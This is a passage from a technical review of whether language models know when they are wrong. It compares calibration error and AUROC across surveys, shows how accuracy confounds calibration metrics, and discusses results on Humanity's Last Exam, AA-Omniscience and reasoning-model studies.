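A model's stated confidence may be something it has learned to write rather than a report of an internal signal. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) avoided asking for confidence by adapting a method from research on animals that can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, the model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions separately, and the model learns how often the teammate is right. The model then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect which questions it would get wrong should delegate those.

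A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore measured how strongly delegation correlated with the model's own earlier performance after controlling for visible signs of difficulty. The remaining correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.5 in the best cases, and they varied between question sets. Models relied heavily on the visible signs, and some had a bias against delegating that Ackerman attributes to RLHF. But among the 17 models, newer ones did significantly better.

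Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, checks whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to choose a different one. Newer and larger models were again more likely to succeed, but the effect was modest and the models ranked differently than on the first test. On both question sets, only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 had results that simpler strategies, such as answering at random, could not explain. A model's ability to predict its own answer seems to be separate from its ability to judge whether that answer would be right.

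*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), a small study, found no steady improvement. It used 45 artificial cases in which a model had to decide between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression, with evidence that varied in strength, consistency and completeness. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, had an AUROC of 0.876, and in an exploratory comparison newer or nominally stronger GPT models did not necessarily do better. The task is narrow and there were few errors, so the result doesn't outweigh the larger surveys, but it is a reason not to assume that the general trend holds in a particular use.

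### Where the surveys agree

In the larger surveys, more capable models tend to rank their right answers above their wrong ones more reliably. This holds for answer-letter probabilities, stated confidence and, more weakly, decisions to delegate. The pattern appears across a wide range of models, but there are many exceptions among models of similar capability.

These results don't show that self-knowledge is one general ability that appears regardless of which signal is used to measure it. Twenty of Cacioli's models had also taken a different test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The models' AUROCs on that test did not correlate with their AUROCs on MMLU. Three Gemma 3 models gave usable signals when choosing which answers to keep, but their stated confidence on MMLU was nearly useless. The two tests used different questions as well as different signals,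 so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

The surveys also disagree about which subjects confidence works best on. Tao and colleagues found AUROC more than 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. In Cacioli's survey, confidence worked best on applied professional subjects, including law and medicine, and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. Tao and colleagues asked their models to write out some reasoning, while Cacioli asked for the answer first. That could explain the difference in mathematics, where working through the steps may reveal whether a model can solve the problem.

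The surveys agree less about calibration. Tao and colleagues found that calibration generally improved with model size, while Plaut and colleagues found no relation between calibration and accuracy. Neither survey separated changes in the models' confidence from the effect of accuracy.

### How accuracy changes calibration error

Consider two models that always state 90% confidence. One is right 60% of the time and the other 85%. Their calibration errors are

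$$|0.60-0.90| = 0.30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |0.85-0.90| = 0.05$$

The second model looks six times better calibrated, but both models have an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score also improves, from 0.33 to 0.13, even though discrimination is unchanged.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this argument to models whose confidence varies. Let $a$ be accuracy, $\mu_1$ the average confidence on right answers and $\mu_0$ the average on wrong ones. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, then

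$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

Suppose a model averages 95% confidence on its right answers and 85% on its wrong ones. At 60% accuracy its ECE is 0.31. If accuracy rises to 85% and the two averages stay the same, ECE falls to 0.085. Each ten-point gain in accuracy lowers ECE by 0.09, even though the model still averages 85% confidence on its wrong answers.

Dividing ECE by the error rate, a rough correction used earlier to compare base and instruct models, removes this effect only when confidence is close to 100%. For the two models that always state 90%, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.33, so the more accurate model still looks better calibrated.

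*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested 11 instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Much as in the hypothetical example, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, so ECE fell as accuracy rose. The table shows the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on ARC-Challenge.

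| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

Gemma 3's calibration error fell to a tenth of its original value, while its discrimination stayed at chance. The larger Qwen model became better at ranking its answers, but by much less than one would infer from its calibration error.

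Plaut and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and ECE among chat models. If the more accurate models had been no more confident than the others, their ECE would have been much lower. Their token probabilities must therefore have risen by about as much as their accuracy, leaving overconfidence about the same.

### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang and colleagues compare models after matching their shares of right and wrong answers. They propose three methods for researchers to use together.

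The simplest way to compare two models at equal accuracy is to keep only the questions that both got right or both got wrong. The models have the same accuracy on these questions, so any difference in ECE must come from their confidence. In the experiments, this method kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, with a median of 78%.

**Reweighting answers.** This method keeps every question but changes how much each answer counts. If model A has accuracy $a_A$ and the less accurate model B has accuracy $a_B$, each of A's answers gets the weight

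$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two models have accuracies of 0.85 and 0.60. Weighting each of the stronger model's right answers by 0.71 and each of its wrong answers by 2.67 lowers its weighted accuracy to 0.60. If both models always state 90% confidence, both now have an ECE of 0.30, which reflects their identical confidence.

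**Sharing the answers.** Both models judge the same pool of answers, one from each model, and the researchers compare how well calibrated their judgements are. This removes differences in what they judge. It also changes the task, because each model now rates the other's answers as well as its own, and a tendency to favour its own can affect the result.

Yang and colleagues applied these methods to three pairs of small and large models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-oss with 20 and 120 billion. They used two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and FreshQA) and three tests that require more reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and LiveBench). The confidence signals were stated confidence, P(True) and sample consistency.

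They also compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-oss models with high and low reasoning effort. The long chain of thought in thinking mode usually makes a model more accurate, so the same confound affects claims that thinking improves calibration.

Without any control, the larger a model's lead in accuracy over another, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). The table gives four examples, with ECE in percentage points. Each cell lists the smaller or non-thinking model's figure first and the larger or thinking model's second.

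| Comparison | Accuracy | ECE, no control | ECE, matched questions | ECE, reweighted | ECE, shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, TriviaQA, stated confidence | 41.4, 71.7 | 32.8, 20.6 | 27.0, 27.6 | 32.8, 40.0 | 28.4, 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, MMLU-Pro, stated confidence | 31.6, 57.6 | 57.3, 28.5 | 49.4, 34.1 | 57.7, 40.2 | 47.5, 28.5 |
| Qwen3 8B without and with thinking, LiveBench, stated confidence | 38.5, 77.0 | 55.4, 16.0 | 30.8, 30.7 | 55.1, 53.4 | 19.1, 38.5 |
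| Qwen3 8B without and with thinking, TriviaQA, P(True) | 45.3, 60.3 | 38.6, 34.7 | 35.3, 39.8 | 38.6, 46.9 | 34.9, 30.2 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model's 12-point calibration advantage on TriviaQA disappears on matched questions and becomes a 7-point disadvantage after reweighting, but the model is still better calibrated when both models judge the same answers. The larger Llama model keeps its advantage under all three controls, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the calibration differences between larger and smaller models. On LiveBench, thinking appears to reduce Qwen3's calibration error by 39 points, but almost none of that reduction remains after matching or reweighting.

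Yang and colleagues call it a reversal when the model that looked better calibrated before the control looks worse after it. In comparisons of small and large models, between 0% and 53% (8 of 15) of rankings reversed, depending on the signal, the control and the metric (ECE or Brier score). In comparisons of thinking and non-thinking modes, the rate reached 65% for sample consistency with shared answers. For stated confidence, it reached 60% with reweighting and 50% with matched questions.

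Many of these reversals are uncertain. They occurred in 265 of the 720 comparisons (about 37%), but when Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, only 122 of the 265 reversed in at least 95% of the samples. So about one comparison in six shows a clear reversal. Reversals were much more common when the two accuracies differed by more than ten points, as expected from the confound.

The pattern also appears when answers can be partly right. Yang and colleagues had the two Qwen2.5 models write programs and predict what fraction of the test cases each program would pass. Without a control, the larger model's ECE was 8.0 points lower, but it was 5.9 points higher on programs with matching scores and 8.5 points higher after reweighting. The results were similar when the models had to follow several instructions at once.

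### What a reversal means

A reversal does not show that users should trust the larger model's confidence less. Suppose the smaller model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while the larger model always states 85% and is right 85% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting to equalise accuracy lowers the larger model's accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 85%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.25 while the smaller model's stays at 0. The increase comes from the reweighting, since the larger model's confidence matches its accuracy on the original data.

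Reweighted ECE is therefore a poor replacement for ordinary ECE. Someone deciding how much to trust a stated confidence of 85% needs the ordinary figure, measured on questions like their own. Reweighting is useful for testing the stronger claim that a model is better calibrated because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' results show that a lower ECE often does not support that claim.

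Their matched questions provide more direct evidence, because they include errors that both models made. On all three signals, these shared errors had lower confidence on the whole than answers both models got right. But many of them still scored near the top of the scale on stated confidence and P(True), while fewer did on sample consistency.

Tao and colleagues' averages show the same pattern for reasoning models, which had much lower ECE than non-reasoning models but only modestly higher AUROC. They also report that reasoning reduced the proportion of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the drop in ECE. The modest gain in AUROC is better evidence of improved self-knowledge than the large drop in ECE.

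### What can distort AUROC

Reweighting does not affect AUROC, because it gives all right answers one weight and all wrong answers another. The confound that affects ECE therefore does not explain the correlation between accuracy and AUROC. AUROC can still change for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, such as the mix of easy and hard questions.

Suppose a model's confidence depends only on whether a question is easy or hard for it. The model is right on 95% of its easy questions and 60% of its hard ones, and it states those percentages as its confidence. Within each group, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. As a model becomes more capable, more of the questions in a fixed test become easy for it. The table shows the effect of this shift on a test of 200 questions.

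| Hard questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 63.5% | 0.57 | 1 of 73 |
| 100 | 77.5% | 0.75 | 5 of 45 |
| 20 | 91.5% | 0.70 | 9 of 17 |

AUROC rises and then falls, although how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from errors within each group never changes. This could explain some of the correlation between accuracy and AUROC in the surveys, since nearly every question is hard for a weak model. As in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the share of errors made with high confidence rises even though calibration stays perfect.

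AUROC also depends on the type of question. The models Plaut and colleagues tested were about as accurate on WinoGrande as on HellaSwag (59% and 58%), but their average AUROC was 0.58 on WinoGrande and 0.68 on HellaSwag. The researchers suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences explain the difference, though GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.78 on that test. AUROCs from different tests are therefore hard to compare, even when accuracy is the same.

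A newer model can also get a higher AUROC without becoming much less confident in the mistakes it still makes. In Cacioli's comparison of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77, mostly because the newer model made fewer errors. Of the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, the newer one answered 83% correctly, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. On the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was 91%.

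Claude Opus improved differently. AUROC rose from 0.71 in version 4.1 to 0.80 in version 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence in the errors that remained fell from 89% to 81%. Selecting questions on which the older model was very confident could by itself make a fall more likely, but this is probably not the main explanation, because the same selection showed no fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

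Even so, Opus 4.5 gave at least 70% confidence to 66 of its 79 wrong answers. Its AUROC is high because its right answers had still higher confidence. A user would have to set the confidence threshold well above 70% to catch most of the errors.

Accurate models make few errors, which makes their AUROC imprecise. Nazzal's figure of 0.876 is based on seven errors in 108 trials. All seven came from two of the 12 combinations of evidence that had a correct answer, and because each case appeared with three versions of the prompt, they involve at most six different cases. Nazzal found that confidence was higher on right answers after adjusting for the strength of the evidence, but seven errors are too few for a precise comparison between models.

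The same problem affects much larger tests. Opus 4.6 made 74 errors on Cacioli's 1,500 questions, but only eight were in the humanities, where the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.42 to 0.94. Cacioli also ran Zhipu's GLM-5 twice on the same 598 questions, three months apart. The model was either right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of the questions, with 35 errors in one run and 38 in the other. Its AUROC rose from 0.70 in the first run to 0.76 in the second, a larger change than most gaps between the leading models.

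A model with 99% accuracy would make only 15 errors on 1,500 questions. Researchers can collect more errors by adding similar questions, which quickly becomes expensive, or by choosing harder ones. Harder questions change the mix of questions in the test, so the resulting AUROC is no longer comparable with older models' AUROC on the easier test.

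## Current models on public benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and AA-Omniscience are public benchmarks hard enough that the strongest models still make many errors. Models must state their confidence with every answer on HLE, and they can decline to answer questions on AA-Omniscience. Neither leaderboard reports AUROC, so the evidence about error discrimination is indirect.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

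The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). HLE has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences, the humanities and other subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest have short, exact answers. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

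The prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the reference answer. From the results, Scale Labs calculates a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, this measure groups answers into bins by confidence, but it squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

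$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. If half the answers are in a bin with a gap of 10 points and half are in a bin with a gap of 50, ECE is 30 points and RMS error is about 36.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is last on the leaderboard, with 2.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 89. The top-ranked model has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. Higher accuracy alone lowers an overconfident model's error, so this gap may not reflect a large improvement in self-knowledge. As a baseline, the table's last column gives the error each model would have if it always claimed 100% confidence (100 minus its accuracy).

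| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 (high effort) | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second-ranked model | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
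| Top-ranked model | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration error is 50 points lower for the top-ranked model than for GPT-4o. The baseline, which is the error a model would have if it claimed certainty every time, is 52 points lower, so higher accuracy can account for the whole improvement. The top-ranked model's error is only 6 points below its baseline, compared with 8 points for GPT-4o.

The two models with about 46.5% accuracy show that capability does little to determine calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a calibration error of 51, close to that of a model that is always certain. The second-ranked model has a calibration error of 20, so its average stated confidence can't have been much above two-thirds. But it could have got the same score by giving every answer a confidence of 66.5%, which would not help anyone find its wrong answers.

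### Lower confidence without better ranking

OpenAI's o3 had a far lower calibration error than the company's earlier reasoning models, but its stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than random numbers. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the confidence was informative by replacing each stated value with a random number between 0 and 100 and leaving the answers unchanged. The calibration error was 36 with random confidence and 34 with o3's own. The older o1 did much worse than random, with an error of 83 against 45.

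o1 stated 93% confidence on average, while o3's confidences averaged 55% and were spread almost evenly over the whole range. On a test where most answers are wrong, o3's lower confidence alone reduces its calibration error. Han and colleagues plotted o3's accuracy at each level of confidence and saw no strong relationship between the two.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, o3 was right 96.7% of the time, but its average confidence was only 84%. Its calibration error was 24, compared with 3 for the smaller o4-mini. Asking o3 to justify its confidence raised the average to 90% and reduced the error to 9, although o3 did not provide the justification. Part of o3's apparent advantage on HLE therefore came from a general tendency to state lower confidence. Still, all four OpenAI models in the study were less confident on HLE than on GSM8K, so their confidence partly reflected how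 hard the test was.

The top-ranked model has an RMS calibration error of 39, higher than the error of about 29 that random confidences spread evenly from 0 to 100 would give at its accuracy of 54.8%. Always stating 50% would give an error of only 5. Both baselines do well because accuracy is close to 50%, but neither can separate right answers from wrong ones. The second-ranked model's error of 20 is lower than random confidence would give, but the leaderboard does not show whether the model was more confident on the answers it got right. Scale Labs could measure this by calculating an AUROC from the confidences it already collects.

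### How the choice of questions affects calibration

The earliest HLE results probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence, because contributors chose questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Human experts reviewed an exact-answer question only if several models had answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question only if the models had done no better than chance. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter.

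Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 70% confidence on every question in a large pool. If researchers keep only the questions it gets wrong, its accuracy on those questions is zero and its calibration error is 70 percentage points. The real filter used several models, so it inflated each one's calibration error by less than in this example. Newer models were not used in the filter, so it should distort their results less. Some of the decline in calibration error since the first models may therefore come from how the test was built.

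Some of HLE's reference answers are also disputed. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the test, so if the same proportion held for all questions in these subjects, about 5% of HLE's reference answers would be wrong. The filter would easily have let such questions through, because a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

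Reference-answer errors of this size can't explain the top-ranked model's calibration error of 39, but they matter more as accuracy rises. If a model scores 80% on a test where 5% of the reference answers are wrong, up to a quarter of the answers marked wrong could be correct, and high confidence in them may be justified.

The benchmark's creators have released corrected versions. HLE-Rolling, updated in September 2026, includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80%. A model with that accuracy that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 20, the same as the second-ranked model on the original HLE. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable.

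### Abstention on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests whether a model acts on its uncertainty by declining to answer. It does not collect confidence figures. The original set of 6,000 questions, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The models have no search tools and are instructed in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

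A grading model sorts each response into one of four categories. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the three main scores are

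$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt does not include this rule, so how sure a model has to be before it answers depends largely on its training, including any incentive to guess that came from other benchmarks.

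In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues found that among models with public weights, larger models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had only 16% accuracy but a lower hallucination rate of 26%.

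The differences between developers were even larger in the fall of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

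General capability doesn't explain these differences. Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59 on the Intelligence Index in November, but their hallucination rates differ by a factor of more than four. The index is not fully independent of AA-Omniscience, which is one of the nine tests it combines. As in the surveys of many models, training methods differ along with size, so the rates can't isolate the effect of size on a model's caution.

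According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. The model's size is the same in both cases, so this difference comes from how it is run.

### Why a low hallucination rate is not error discrimination

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Such a small model is unlikely to be able to answer many of the questions correctly, and its low rate alone does not show that it can distinguish those questions from the rest.

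A model that cannot recognise its errors can have a lower hallucination rate than one that recognises most of them. For example, two models might each get 50 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. The first answers ten questions chosen at random and declines the other 90. It gets five right and five wrong, so its hallucination rate is 5/(5 + 90), or about 5%. The second declines 45 of the 50 questions it would get wrong and only five of the 50 it would get right. It gives 45 right answers and five wrong ones, so its rate is 5/(5 + 50), or about 9%.

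The second model scores 40 on the benchmark's index, and the first scores 0. But the index also depends on knowledge, so a model that answers every question and gets 70% right would also score 40, without identifying any of its errors. To measure discrimination, testers would have to make the models answer the questions they declined and check how many of those answers were right.

A model that refused every question would score 0 on the index, enough to place fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The most cautious of the 36 still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the benchmark could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model would then raise its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeded one-third.

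### Wrong answers as a share of all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly, so it does not show how many wrong answers users will see. That share is

$$\frac{i}{c+p+i+a} = (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{hallucination rate}$$

Multiplying the share of questions a model did not get right by its hallucination rate gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. This is 22% for Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.84 × 0.26) and 49% for GPT-5 at high effort (0.61 × 0.81). For newer models, subtracting the index from accuracy gives the same share. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%.

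The last column of the table shows wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers. Fable 5.2 took version 1.1 of the test, which is harder because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that most models could answer. The other four models took version 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
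| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 because it abstained more often. The answers it did give were no more reliable, and more than half of each model's answers were wrong. The extra abstentions help if an expert takes every question the model doesn't answer, but they don't give a reader more reason to trust a particular answer.

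Fable 5.1 gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, mainly because it knew more. On the questions it did not get right, it still gave a wrong answer almost three-quarters of the time rather than abstaining. Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy of any model on the newer version of the benchmark, but it also gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

The Gemini models show that a model can be highly capable without guessing so much. Argon's hallucination rate of 4% means that it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Carbon's limit at high effort is 11%, also below Fable 5.2's 12%.

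### When abstention does reveal self-knowledge

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported. Accuracy barely changed, at 55% for the newer model and 56% for the older one in figures from Artificial Analysis. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell by about 17 and right answers by a net of about one. Random abstention is an unlikely explanation, because it would have removed right answers along with wrong ones.

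OpenAI's models showed a similar change at a higher level of capability. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% comes from the harder version of the test, so it does not necessarily mean that the improvement reversed.

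Neither comparison isolates the ability to recognise errors. A newer model might know more, and its additional correct answers could hide correct answers that it wrongly withheld. Or it might recognise errors only as well as its predecessor but require more certainty before answering. In that case, the older model already had a useful internal signal but did not use it.

At its release, Carbon had the highest score of any model on AA-Omniscience, so it can't have achieved its 11% hallucination rate by declining almost every question, as a very small model might. It answered many questions correctly and abstained on most of the others. Models probably don't get results like this by memorising test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of the original questions, and across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average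 of only 0.2 points.

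## Reasoning models and agents predicting their own success

Much of the recent rise in capability comes from long reasoning and tool use. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program, and receives the result before choosing the next. Reasoning and tool use could both give a model better evidence about its own work, since a chain of thought may expose a contradiction and a program may fail a test. But a long argument for a wrong answer can also raise the model's confidence in that answer.

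### Three studies of reasoning and stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with instruct models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of factual questions and four of multiple-choice questions that need more reasoning. They then picked one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC.

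Higher accuracy does not explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly, compared with 64% for its instruct counterpart. GLM-Z1 still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice questions, the instruct model had the higher AUROC. The instruct models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to choose the closest one. Yoon and colleagues consider this an unearned advantage. A missing answer is still a real sign of error, though this sign would not be available on questions without options.

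To find out which part of the reasoning helps, they edited the chains of thought of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model, and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. On TriviaQA, removing the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing the passage in which it assessed its own confidence had a much smaller effect. Removing hedges such as "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but raised AUROC to 0.837, so the hedges made the model less overconfident without helping its confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

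Instruct models improved too when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy went only from 78% to 80%. Yoon and colleagues also report that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with model size. But forcing the models to reason for longer did not reliably help.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

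More worryingly, on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, their average confidence rose from low to high effort by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. ECE on these questions equals average confidence because every answer is wrong. Mei and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so confidence in right answers may have risen just as much.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that the effect depended on the questions. They compared instruct models with models fine-tuned on long chains of thought and with models also trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On mathematics, science and logic, the reasoning models did better on nearly every measure. DeepSeek-R1 got 89% of a set of logic puzzles right, against 50% for the instruct model DeepSeek-V3. R1 also had a lower ECE (0.081 against 0.389) and a higher AUROC (0.908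 against 0.696).

Yang and colleagues' comparisons at equal accuracy suggest that much of this fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. The rise in AUROC is harder to attribute to higher accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the remaining errors became harder to find, although their results point to better error detection. They also measured the share of answers flagged for low confidence that were wrong, averaged over all thresholds. On competition mathematics, this score fell from 0.959 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model to 0.753 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But flagging answers at random would give a score equal to the share of wrong answers, which fell from 90% to 34%. The margin over random flagging therefore grew from about 0.06 to 0.41.

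### Why the results on factual questions differ

Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions, while Zeng and colleagues often found it worse in the smaller reasoning models. Both studies tested three of the same models, so their results can be compared directly. Each cell below gives the figures for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, in that order. Skywork-OR1-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with added reinforcement learning.

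| Questions | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 72%, 73%, 74% | 0.129, 0.042, 0.052 | 0.769, 0.782, 0.795 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 52%, 49%, 47% | 0.297, 0.195, 0.219 | 0.720, 0.749, 0.759 |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 35%, 36%, 36% | 0.438, 0.483, 0.442 | 0.732, 0.769, 0.789 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 5%, 7%, 7% | 0.623, 0.702, 0.624 | 0.615, 0.611, 0.615 |

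The disagreement is mostly about calibration. AUROC rose a little on three of the sets and stayed the same on SimpleQA, where the models knew almost none of the answers. All four sets are factual, so the difference between factual and reasoning questions cannot explain the ECE results. Difficulty fits the results better, since reasoning lowered ECE on sets where the models knew about half the answers or more, but not on sets where they knew about a third or fewer. A model can perhaps check a fact it half remembers by considering alternatives, but reasoning cannot supply a fact it never learned.

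The format of the confidence statement probably matters less. Yoon and colleagues also tried plain percentages and purely verbal labels, and the reasoning models still did better. Zeng and colleagues tried three prompts, and with each, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a higher ECE than its instruct counterpart on SimpleQA and FreshQA.

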